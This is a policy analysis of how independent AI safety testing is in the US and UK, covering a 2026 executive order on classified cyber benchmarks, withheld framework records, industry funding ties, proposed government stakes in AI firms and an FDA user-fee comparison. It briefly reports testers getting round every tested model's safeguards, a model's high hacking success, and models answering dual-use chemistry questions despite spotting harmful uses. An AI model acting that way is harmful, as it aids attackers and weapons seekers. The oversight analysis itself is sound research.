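President Trump signed the order behind the halt on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main testing role to security agencies and reduces NIST to a body that they consult. The process has five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark, or standard test, of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
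2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
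5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The developer therefore keeps the final decision on release, at least formally.

The order does not clearly separate the person who sets the standard from the person who applies it. Read strictly, it assigns the NSA's director to determine the threshold and names nobody else to judge individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director does both and objects that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. If the benchmark leaves out an important kind of attack, the official who approved it will also declare that a model falls below the threshold. Because the test is classified, a university laboratory cannot repeat it and find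 the gap.

The NSA has its own interests in the result because it is both an examiner and a likely customer. Three days after the order, the President issued a memorandum directing the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. This might make the NSA reluctant to quarrel with a developer, but the agency might also favor a lower threshold, which would give it an early look at more models.

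The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, act as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict work for others, so they do not depend on developers for income, and they already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Adding this step would take time and money. The centres would also still depend on the Defense Department, which funds them and includes the NSA. They could probably judge a developer's model freely, but they would have more to lose by telling their sponsor that its benchmark was poor.

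The order also does not settle what happens when testers and developers disagree. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a company could apparently release its model over the government's objections, though it would risk retaliation. According to the same analysis, an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as the President's AI adviser, reportedly helped to delay the order, then dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. Some developers have also made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him, and can lobby him directly. Companies can therefore influence testing through politicians even when the testers take nothing from them.

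The benchmark may also lack money and staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmark will get. CISA, one of the three bodies that must build it, has lost a third of its staff under the administration, according to the Brennan Center. An agency without enough specialists would have to rely on developers' own explanations of their models, even if its funding were independent.

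### The documents the government withheld

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and they have not published it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for it on 1 September to find out what it contains, which companies take part and what law supports it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) said these revealed the framework "very partly".

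On 30 October the government refused to release any of a second batch of 30 records, 60 pages in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which draws on the refusal letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September. The records include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft of the executive order. The other 46 pages are messages to AI developers naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privilege that protects internal advice.

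A secret benchmark is defensible, because developers could train their models to pass a published one. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend, because disclosing who decides, how a company can appeal and what happens after 30 days would not reveal any test questions. The messages about trusted partners also matter, because the government derived the names from confidential customer lists that the companies supplied, so officials now help decide which customers get a valuable product first. Developers have a commercial interest in those decisions, and outsiders cannot check whether a developer's cooperation in testing affects them.

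Congress has also struggled to get answers. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, says the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covers the whole department, but it suggests that a legislator who suspected a test was biased would struggle to find out whether it was.

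### What the companies contribute

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI, has given the centre a safety benchmark developed under a joint research agreement that the two announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark, DualChem, which is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered anyway.

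Scale has close ties to the companies whose models such a benchmark measures. It sells training data to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta, which builds its own models, paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of the company and hired its chief executive. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that people can trust the results because the models have never seen the questions. The test therefore depends on Scale keeping the questions secret, even though its data customers would benefit from knowing them. Meta would also gain if the questions happened to suit its models.

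Some features of the project reduce the danger. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Fenkell said that analysing the results and making policy were the government's job. The main finding is also not favourable to the industry, though it is an average over 30 models and does not single out any company. CAISSI could resolve much of the remaining doubt by adding secret questions that Scale has never seen and comparing the scores. If models from Scale's customers did much better on Scale's questions than on the government's, the centre would have reason to investigate.

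The other contribution is far larger and does not fund safety testing. In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium that supports the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI. According to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026), the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1 billion and $500 million respectively, and OpenAI pledged $200 million. Anthropic and Google were among the other donors. The total is 240 times the testing centre's present annual budget, and OpenAI's share is 20 times that budget.

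A pledge to a science programme gives the donor no say over a safety test, but it can create an indirect conflict of interest. Researchers who rely on a company's credits will want the supply to continue, and the government may need the same researchers' advice on whether a model could help someone make a weapon. NIST allows evaluators from across government to join its tests. If Energy Department scientists take part, their managers should keep those who rely on a company's credits away from tests of that company's models.

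### The British institute

According to ABC News, UK AISI has roughly $80 million a year in public money, about eight times as much as its American counterpart. It can therefore hire more specialists and build more of its own tests, but it still needs developers' consent to see unreleased models. Microsoft's agreement with UK AISI, which it announced together with the American one, covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

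The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for helping the AI industry grow. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services and the wider economy. It signed another with OpenAI that July, covering public services, investment in infrastructure and the exchange of technical information with the institute, and one with Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda are not binding contracts, but a minister who hopes that a developer will build a data centre in Britain has a reason to fear a damning report on its latest model. The institute's researchers work for that minister, although they do not have the same incentive themselves.

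AI companies also contribute to the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The institute runs grant selection, which keeps donors out of individual decisions. OpenAI stated that its money would fund more of the projects that had already passed review and would not influence which were chosen. Because the grants pay for outside research, losing a donor would not directly cut the budget for testing that company's models. The institute might still hesitate to upset a donor to a programme it is proud of, a risk it could reduce by asking for several years' money in advance.

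UK AISI's publications offer a partial check on all these ties. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) named an Anthropic model and gave detailed results for it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

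Those alarming results were not clearly unwelcome to Anthropic, which had already limited access to the model because of its hacking ability. A high score also advertises a capable product. Findings about weak safeguards are a better test of independence, since no developer wants to advertise those. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute stated that its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested. This reflected badly on its partners as a group, but the report did not rank them by name, so no single company had to defend the worst result.

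AISI reports more openly on open-weight models than on its partners' models. It has published cyber results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and planned the same tests for Kimi K3 once Moonshot had released the weights. As in the United States, testers can name such models without risking access. This difference is the clearest sign in Britain that testers depend on companies for access, though it does not show that anyone softened a finding. A table naming each partner's model and the hours testers needed to defeat its safeguards would be much stronger evidence of independence.

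The American and British institutes test models from many of the same companies, and both need the companies' consent. If fear of losing access were the main reason the American institute went silent, the British institute should have gone silent too. The comparison is rough, because the institutes have different budgets and the Mythos report came out before the American halt, but it suggests that the White House was the main cause. Pressure from companies seems a more likely reason that neither government has published a league table of safeguards.

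### The case for closeness

ABC News reports that some people see the centre's move towards the White House as an opportunity to gain prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the centre's leaders closer to where the administration decides AI policy. This argument deserves some weight, because an accurate report achieves little if nobody with power reads it, and a remote office with $10 million is easy to ignore. Staff who brief the President's advisers could get a dangerous model delayed when a published report would have come too late.

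So far the move has produced more supervision than money, and the arrangement is informal. If the centre's prominence depends on the favour of two officials, it can lose that prominence when they leave or when a finding displeases them. Congress could give the centre the same influence more securely by requiring agencies to respond in writing to its findings.

Because the centre works closely with developers, they have given it unreleased models and versions without safeguards, neither of which it could buy. Budd describes its experts as a trusted resource for the leading laboratories. Microsoft argues that governments and companies must work together to test for national security risks because each has part of the necessary knowledge. A tester that kept its distance from the companies might produce reports that nobody suspected of bias but that missed the most serious dangers.

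The two kinds of closeness can also conflict. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and that the company disabled access to them. According to the Brennan Center, a warning from another company had apparently prompted the order. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the labelling unconstitutional.

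The 12 June order may have been justified on security grounds, but it came from the department that houses the testing centre, and other developers will have noticed. A company that shares a model without its safeguards gives the government evidence that officials could use to restrict its sales. It may accept that risk if it trusts the testers to report the evidence fairly, but its safest course is to share less if it believes officials will use a finding to punish a company they dislike or help a rival they favour. Government ownership of shares in some developers would add to that suspicion.

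## Proposals for government shares in the AI companies being tested

By 2026, US politicians and AI companies were discussing how the public could share in the industry's profits. Under some of these plans, the federal government would own part of the companies whose models it already tests. A bad test result could then cost the government money, even though its testing centre charges no fees.

### The plans

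At the start of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed in a newspaper article that the government take half of each leading AI company. On 5 June, President Trump told reporters that pieces of the companies could go to the American public, which would become "a partner". He also spoke of "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Trump said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on certain economic issues (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

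Trump seems to have got the idea of government stakes in AI companies from OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026) traces his interest to a conversation with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who suggested using donated shares to start a public wealth fund. The fund could pay citizens directly, as Alaska does with its oil revenue. By June 2026 the White House and OpenAI had been discussing the idea for more than a year. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) reports that the talks were at an early stage and might lead to similar stakes in other developers.

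Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes much further. Any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would have to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half of the company. A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote these shares and appoint directors to the company's board. Each year Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value, less running costs, on payments to citizens and on services such as health care. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

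In early July a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). On 18 October the company instead committed 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that it will own itself. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Counting earlier pledges by founders and staff, about 20 per cent of the company's shares are now meant for the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

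Because the company owns the fund, the government would lose nothing directly if Anthropic's shares fell. But if the fund supported a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the nonprofit could have a conflict of interest, because its future grants would depend partly on the share price of a company it might be testing.

Government stakes in AI developers still appear to be only proposals as of December 2026. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 20 October 2026) described OpenAI's plan as preliminary and likely to need approval from Congress. Sanders's plan would certainly need approval, because it is a tax. If a company donated its shares and the income went into the general Treasury, Congress would still have to approve any spending of that income. The reports do not specify whether the income would go there or into a separate fund.

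The government already owns shares in other technology companies. By June 2026 the administration had invested directly in at least ten companies, including the chipmaker Intel. In May the Commerce Department, which also houses the AI testing centre, agreed to give about $2 billion in grants to nine companies working on quantum computing in exchange for shares.

### What a failed test could cost

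Suppose the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI. At the company's valuation of $852 billion after a funding round in March 2026, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If government testers found that a new model would readily help a novice to make a biological weapon, and investors reacted by cutting the company's value by a tenth, the government's stake would lose $4.26 billion in value. That loss would be 426 times the testing centre's annual budget of $10 million.

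The figures depend mainly on the size of the stake:

| Stake | Value of stake | Loss if the company's value falls by a tenth | Loss as a multiple of the centre's annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $4.26 billion | 426 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1 trillion, its reported hope for a stock market listing | $50 billion | $5 billion | 500 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $965 billion | $48.25 billion | $4.83 billion | 483 |
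| 50% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $426 billion | $42.6 billion | 4,260 |

The fall of a tenth is an assumption, and the loss would exist only on paper unless the government sold. Sanders's bill limits yearly spending to 5 per cent of the fund's value, so a loss of $4.26 billion would reduce that spending by $213 million, or about 60 cents for each American, which voters would hardly notice. But Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the full fund could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. If bad safety news cut the whole industry's value by a tenth, each person would lose about $100 a year, which would give voters a reason to resent strict testing.

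A government with unequal stakes could also profit from a failed test. If it owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and a bad result for Anthropic raised OpenAI's value by 2 per cent, the treasury would gain $852 million. Anthropic would then have good reason to doubt that the testers were neutral, even if they were. Equal stakes in every developer would remove most of the incentive to favour one company, but would give the government an interest in protecting the industry as a whole.

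### Why the testers might not bend

The $4.26 billion loss would not come out of the testers' pay or the centre's budget. The testers would receive no dividends and, with fixed salaries, would not gain financially from hiding the flaw. A treasury stake also would not change V, the value of a client's future business to the tester. Comparing the loss with the centre's budget shows how much government money would be at risk, but not that a tester would write a different report.

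The shareholder might not want leniency either, because concealing a flaw may only postpone the loss. Suppose the flaw could later cause an accident that halved the company's value. The government's stake would lose $21.3 billion in such an accident, five times what it would lose from the bad test result. If the chance of the accident were above 20 per cent, a patient shareholder would be better off with an honest report. The government would also have to deal with the deaths and damage, which an ordinary investor can largely ignore.

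Even without owning shares, the government already gains when an AI developer prospers, because it collects 21 per cent of corporate profits in federal tax. Few people conclude that this prevents federal safety inspectors from judging companies fairly.

A share price differs from tax revenue because everyone can see it, it moves within minutes, and politicians can take credit for it. The White House has called its Intel deal a "direct windfall for American taxpayers", and by June Intel's shares had risen fourfold. Officials who boast about a rising price are unlikely to welcome a report from their own testers that makes it fall, since the price would drop immediately and an accident might not happen until the next president is in office.

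Pressure of this kind would reach the testers through the people who control their budget, leadership and publications. The White House has already removed one director of the testing centre and stopped it from publishing its reports, even though it owned no shares in the developers. Shares would give officials another reason to use powers they already have, which seems a more plausible danger than testers worrying about the treasury's investments.

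### How governments regulate what they own

Evidence from environmental regulation suggests that publicly owned facilities can face weaker enforcement even when the regulators gain nothing from public ownership. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private power plants and hospitals regulated under the US Clean Air Act, and public and private water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The public facilities broke the rules significantly more often than the private ones, and regulators were less likely to penalise them when they did.

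Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to how public utilities are funded and governed, rather than to greed. A public utility may need politicians' consent to raise money for better equipment, which can make complying harder for it than for a company. It can also appeal to those politicians when a regulator presses it. Fines are also less effective because taxpayers or local customers end up paying them. A regulator may reasonably decide that a fine would only leave a town with less money to repair its water system.

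These findings apply only loosely to a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI. The company would still have private managers and investors who wanted profits, and a fine would mostly hurt those investors. The public facilities also usually belonged to local governments, while state or federal agencies enforced the rules, so the study cannot show how a regulator behaves when its own government's investments are at risk. It does weaken the argument that testers will be strict as long as they receive no dividends, because those regulators received none either.

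The findings fit Sanders's plan better. A government that owned half of a developer and had directors on its board would share responsibility for the company's decisions. If the testers failed the company's model, they would also be criticising officials who had helped to approve it.

In its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, revised in 2024, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises governments to clearly separate their work as owners from their other functions, particularly market regulation. The guidelines are mainly for companies that the state controls, but the reasoning also applies to smaller stakes worth billions.

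This separation would not be easy in the United States. In 2025 Trump ordered the Treasury and the Commerce Department to draft plans for a national wealth fund (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Both departments also have a role in testing AI, the Treasury through the classified cyber benchmark. If either department ran the fund, its secretary would be responsible both for the value of the shares and for tests that could reduce it.

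### The case for public stakes

Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from the writing, art, code and research of millions of people, so the public should own part of the result. OpenAI argues, more practically, that a public fund would let the many people who own no shares benefit from growth that might otherwise go to investors. If AI replaces many workers, payments from the fund could replace some of their lost wages. Vice President Vance says Trump supports giving Americans a stake and prefers this to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware.

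Owning half of a company could even help safety testing. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. His bill would require the commission to promote public safety, and would protect the government's directors from legal challenge if they put safety ahead of profit. Those directors could press a developer to let testers examine a model before release, making the testers less dependent on the company's consent. With a 5 per cent stake, the government would have much less influence over access but would still have billions of dollars to lose.

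Zuckerman, who is suspicious of the companies' motives, suggests that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition. The worry is reasonable for OpenAI's offer, since a government that owns part of a company has a reason to keep it profitable. But OpenAI has also asked for a stronger testing centre, and nobody has shown that it offered the shares in return for lenient treatment.

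The public could share in the gains without the government owning shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding income support through taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Elon Musk has pledged to give every American child a share in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Under the tax approach, the government would have no shares whose price moves after each test. If shares went directly to people, the government would at least not be the shareholder.

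### Keeping the shareholder apart from the tester

Sanders's bill has strict rules for commissioners, who could not own shares in AI companies or work for one in the five years after leaving the commission. Nobody who had worked for an AI company in the previous two years could become a commissioner. The President could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. These rules address personal conflicts of interest, but not the government's conflict as both owner and tester. The bill has no provision to protect testing bodies from the commission or the Treasury. The commission would also pay its costs from the fund, so its resources would depend on the companies' success.

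A better arrangement would put the fund outside every department that tests AI and give the testers a budget fixed for several years. The testers should publish results on a set timetable, without showing them to the fund's managers first. Once a developer's shares trade on the stock market, managers who learned early of a failed test could sell before other investors knew. According to Roll Call, Sanders's fund could not sell its shares. That would prevent such trading but leave the fund permanently exposed to a small group of companies.

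Norway's oil fund reduces that exposure by investing more than $2 trillion in thousands of companies, so the failure of any one has little effect on the fund. An American fund could start with donated AI shares, sell them gradually on a schedule published in advance, and buy a wide range of investments with the proceeds. Its managers could then diversify without acting on inside information. OpenAI's proposal includes some diversification, because its fund would also invest in companies that use AI.

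If the government mainly wants influence over safety, it could seek the right to test models instead of a financial stake. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the government received a "golden share", which lets it veto factory closures and certain other decisions. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government test each major model before release, but pay no dividends and have no resale value. The government would gain access to the models without a financial reason to want them to pass.

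## Drug review paid for by drug companies

Since 1992, drug companies have helped pay for the US government's review of their own products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States, and company fees now cover about three-quarters of the cost of this review. AI testing is too new to show whether an industry's money changes the verdicts on its products, but researchers have followed hundreds of drugs the FDA approved to see which later turned out to be dangerous.

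The FDA reviews drugs more than it tests them. Companies run the clinical trials, and FDA staff check the data, inspect factories and decide whether the benefits justify the risks. A company that withholds its data gets no approval, so the FDA, unlike the American and British AI institutes, does not have the problem of relying on companies to grant access voluntarily.

### The backlog and the bargain

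In 1992 the average drug review took more than 29 months, and 70 per cent of new medicines won approval in another country first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Slow reviews hurt patients waiting for treatment, and they cost companies money because a drug's patent keeps running during the review.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to aim for set review times. In *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, the health policy scholar Mary Olson credited the programme with a 50 per cent increase in the speed of review. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

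The median is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 months for a priority one, which is for drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatments. About 70 per cent of new medicines now win approval in the United States first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls this a direct result of the fee programme. The Chamber represents businesses that gain from quick approvals, and much else has changed in thirty years, but hiring more reviewers and giving them a deadline is an obvious way to speed up reviews.

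The FDA now aims to decide on 90 per cent of applications for wholly new drugs within 12 months of submission, or 8 months if they have priority. Both refusals and approvals count towards this goal. The FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025) reports 42 such review goals and more than 250 other commitments, such as new guidance and public workshops. No law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines, but it usually does. For standard applications for new drugs, its worst year between 2018 and 2024 was 2020, when it decided 85 per cent on time.

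### What the companies pay

FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the rates for the financial year that began on 1 October 2026, which are slightly lower than those for the year before:

| Fee | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application that needs clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application that needs no clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual fee for each approved product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

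A company pays the application fee when it submits the application. It also pays the annual fee for each prescription product it already sells. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five for one approved application.

Many applicants pay no application fee. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt, and a small company can get a waiver for its first application. In 2025, counted in full-fee equivalents, companies paid for 68 applications and did not pay for about 51. These exemptions raise the fees for other companies, because the FDA sets its fees by dividing a revenue target among the expected payers. It aims to collect 20 per cent of the target from application fees and 80 per cent from annual fees, which work much like a levy on companies with drugs on the market.

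In 2025 fees from drug companies paid for $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion that the FDA spent on drug review, or 77 per cent, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The share was 78 per cent in 2024 and 7 per cent in 1993. Congress added the fees to public funding rather than replacing it. The FDA may collect and spend them only if it also spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025, and the FDA spent $399 million of public money.

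Regulators elsewhere rely on fees even more. In 2022 the journalist Maryanne Demasi reported in The BMJ that industry fees supplied 96 per cent of the budget of Australia's medicines regulator, 89 per cent at the European Medicines Agency and 86 per cent at Britain's regulator. Her figure for the FDA was 65 per cent, below the FDA's own figure for drug review, so shares from different sources are only roughly comparable.

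The share of an agency's budget that comes from company fees matters less than whether companies can take those fees elsewhere. For some medicines in the European Union, unlike in the United States, a company can choose which national agency leads the assessment, so an agency known to be strict may lose business.

### Why one refusal costs the FDA little

A company pays the FDA $4.6 million when it applies for approval of a new drug, and it does not get the money back if the FDA refuses the drug. The FDA refunds three-quarters of the fee if it declines to accept the application for review, or if the company withdraws the application before the FDA accepts it. After that, the FDA may choose to give a refund, but only if it has done no substantial work on the application. The company can usually resubmit a refused application without paying again, so the FDA doesn't profit from a refusal either.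 In the inequality for when leniency is profitable, p, the rise in the chance that the client leaves, is therefore close to zero.

Each approval brings in a new annual fee, but the FDA gets little financial reward for approving a drug because it resets the fee each year to reach a revenue target. In 2025 it planned to collect about $1.18 billion from 2,929 annual fees of $403,889 each. If it had expected one more product, each fee would have been about $138 lower and the target would have stayed the same. An approval that the FDA had not forecast could add at most one extra fee for a year, about 0.03 per cent of its fee income.

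No single company pays enough for the FDA to fear losing its fees. A company with 100 products on the market would have paid about $40 million in annual fees in 2025, less than 3 per cent of the FDA's fee income and far below the auditors' threshold of 10 or 15 per cent.

At the FDA's public meeting in July 2025, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade association with about 1,000 members, said that fees are never tied to the outcome of a review. This is true of individual applications.

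### Where the industry has leverage

The drug industry as a whole has leverage over the FDA that no single company has. The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years unless Congress passes a law to renew it. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate what the FDA will do in return for the money, and the FDA sends the resulting "commitment letter" to Congress.

The law requires the FDA to hold public meetings, publish minutes of its negotiations with the industry within 30 days, and talk to patient and consumer groups at least once a month during the negotiations. These groups can comment, but only the industry negotiates with the FDA. FDA minutes from the latest round show the two sides revising each other's wording until they agreed. BIO (2026) describes itself as "a lead industry negotiator" of the resulting agreement.

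In this round of bargaining, the FDA wanted companies to run their first human trials in the United States and proposed a $10 million penalty for running them abroad. According to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), the industry appeared to have persuaded the agency to offer a $2 million discount for domestic trials instead. The plan that the FDA published in August, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), halves the application fee for companies that run at least one early trial in the country. At present rates, the discount is worth about $2.3 million. The dispute had little to do with safety, but it suggests that the FDA will concede a good deal to get an agreement.

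A review deadline is itself a policy, because it limits how long reviewers can spend investigating a doubt, although the FDA says that the fee talks exclude policy. BIO says that the programme cannot change the legal standard for approval, and called it "a tremendous tool for ensuring that government regulators are accountable". Regulators should be accountable for needless delays, but this arrangement makes them partly accountable to the companies whose products they judge.

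The negotiations also affect which work gets done. For the programme's first ten years, the fees paid for faster review before approval but not for monitoring drugs already on the market. Such monitoring can reveal mistaken approvals, because rare side effects often appear only after many thousands of people have taken a drug. The FDA could spend a limited amount of fee money on this monitoring from 2003, and it received more for it from 2008.

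Consumer and patient groups still object to the priorities. At a meeting in April 2026, some participants worried that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety (minutes in FDA, 2026). They complained that the agreement contained no measure of whether the fees were producing safer drugs, and criticised the exclusion of independent researchers from planned FDA meetings with industry about Sentinel, the system used to detect harm from drugs already in use.

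A threat by drug companies to let the programme lapse would not be very believable, because a lapse would delay their own drugs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to renew the fees well before they expire. Even so, the FDA has more to fear from a lapse, because it would lose the source of 77 per cent of its drug-review money. At the end of the 2025 financial year, its available reserves would have lasted about eleven and a half weeks.

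### Approvals just before the deadline

If deadlines push reviewers into approving drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more problems. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who later helped to set the strict test for capture, looked for this pattern with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. Of the drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines, 14 per cent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The figure for drugs approved at other times was 3 per cent.

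The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but replied in a 151-page memo that the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch" of them. He also released his raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved near their deadlines, 15 per cent had serious safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of the 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to about three.

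These percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors would change them a lot. If the team had wrongly counted four of the 13 and missed four in the other group, the true rates would be 10 and 7 per cent, and few people would consider the difference important.

The pattern may also have an innocent explanation. Drugs with ambiguous trial results take longer to review and are more likely to cause problems later, whether or not there is a deadline. They would therefore collect near the deadline even if no one rushed them.

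Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using a detailed set of FDA approvals. They found that deadlines made decisions pile up just beforehand, and they linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link with safety was no longer robust or statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 paper.

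Neither side was neutral, since Carpenter was defending his own finding and Nardinelli worked for the agency under criticism. The reply weakens the evidence for harm but does not show that deadlines are safe, because serious problems are rare enough that a study could easily miss a real effect. There is fairly good evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions, but the evidence that this made drugs less safe is suggestive at best.

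Even a confirmed link would be evidence against the deadlines, not directly against the fees. The drugs in both groups went through the same largely fee-funded system, and an agency funded entirely by taxpayers might rush in the same way if Congress gave it the same deadlines. The fees matter because the FDA accepted the deadlines to get the fee money.

The exemptions could help to separate the effect of the fees from the effect of the deadlines. About 43 per cent of applications in 2025, measured in full fees, paid nothing, but the FDA had similar deadlines for reviewing them. If reviewers were more lenient with paying applicants, those applicants' drugs should turn out worse than exempt drugs reviewed at the same speed. A fair comparison would be difficult because many of the exempt drugs treat rare diseases and were tested in small trials.

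### Speed, withdrawals and years of life

Olson's *The risk we bear* (2008) comes closest to a direct test of the fees. She counted serious adverse reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, a period that began before the fees and ran well into the programme. She adjusted for how many people used each drug, their age, sex and illnesses, how novel the drug was, and whether patients abroad had taken it first. Faster reviews were associated with a higher number of serious reactions, including an 11 per cent increase in deaths from them.

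Once Olson accounted for review speed, it made little difference to the number of reactions whether a drug had been submitted or approved under the fee system. This suggests that the industry's money did not also make reviewers more lenient. But companies were paying for faster review, so if speed caused the extra reactions, the fees helped cause them too.

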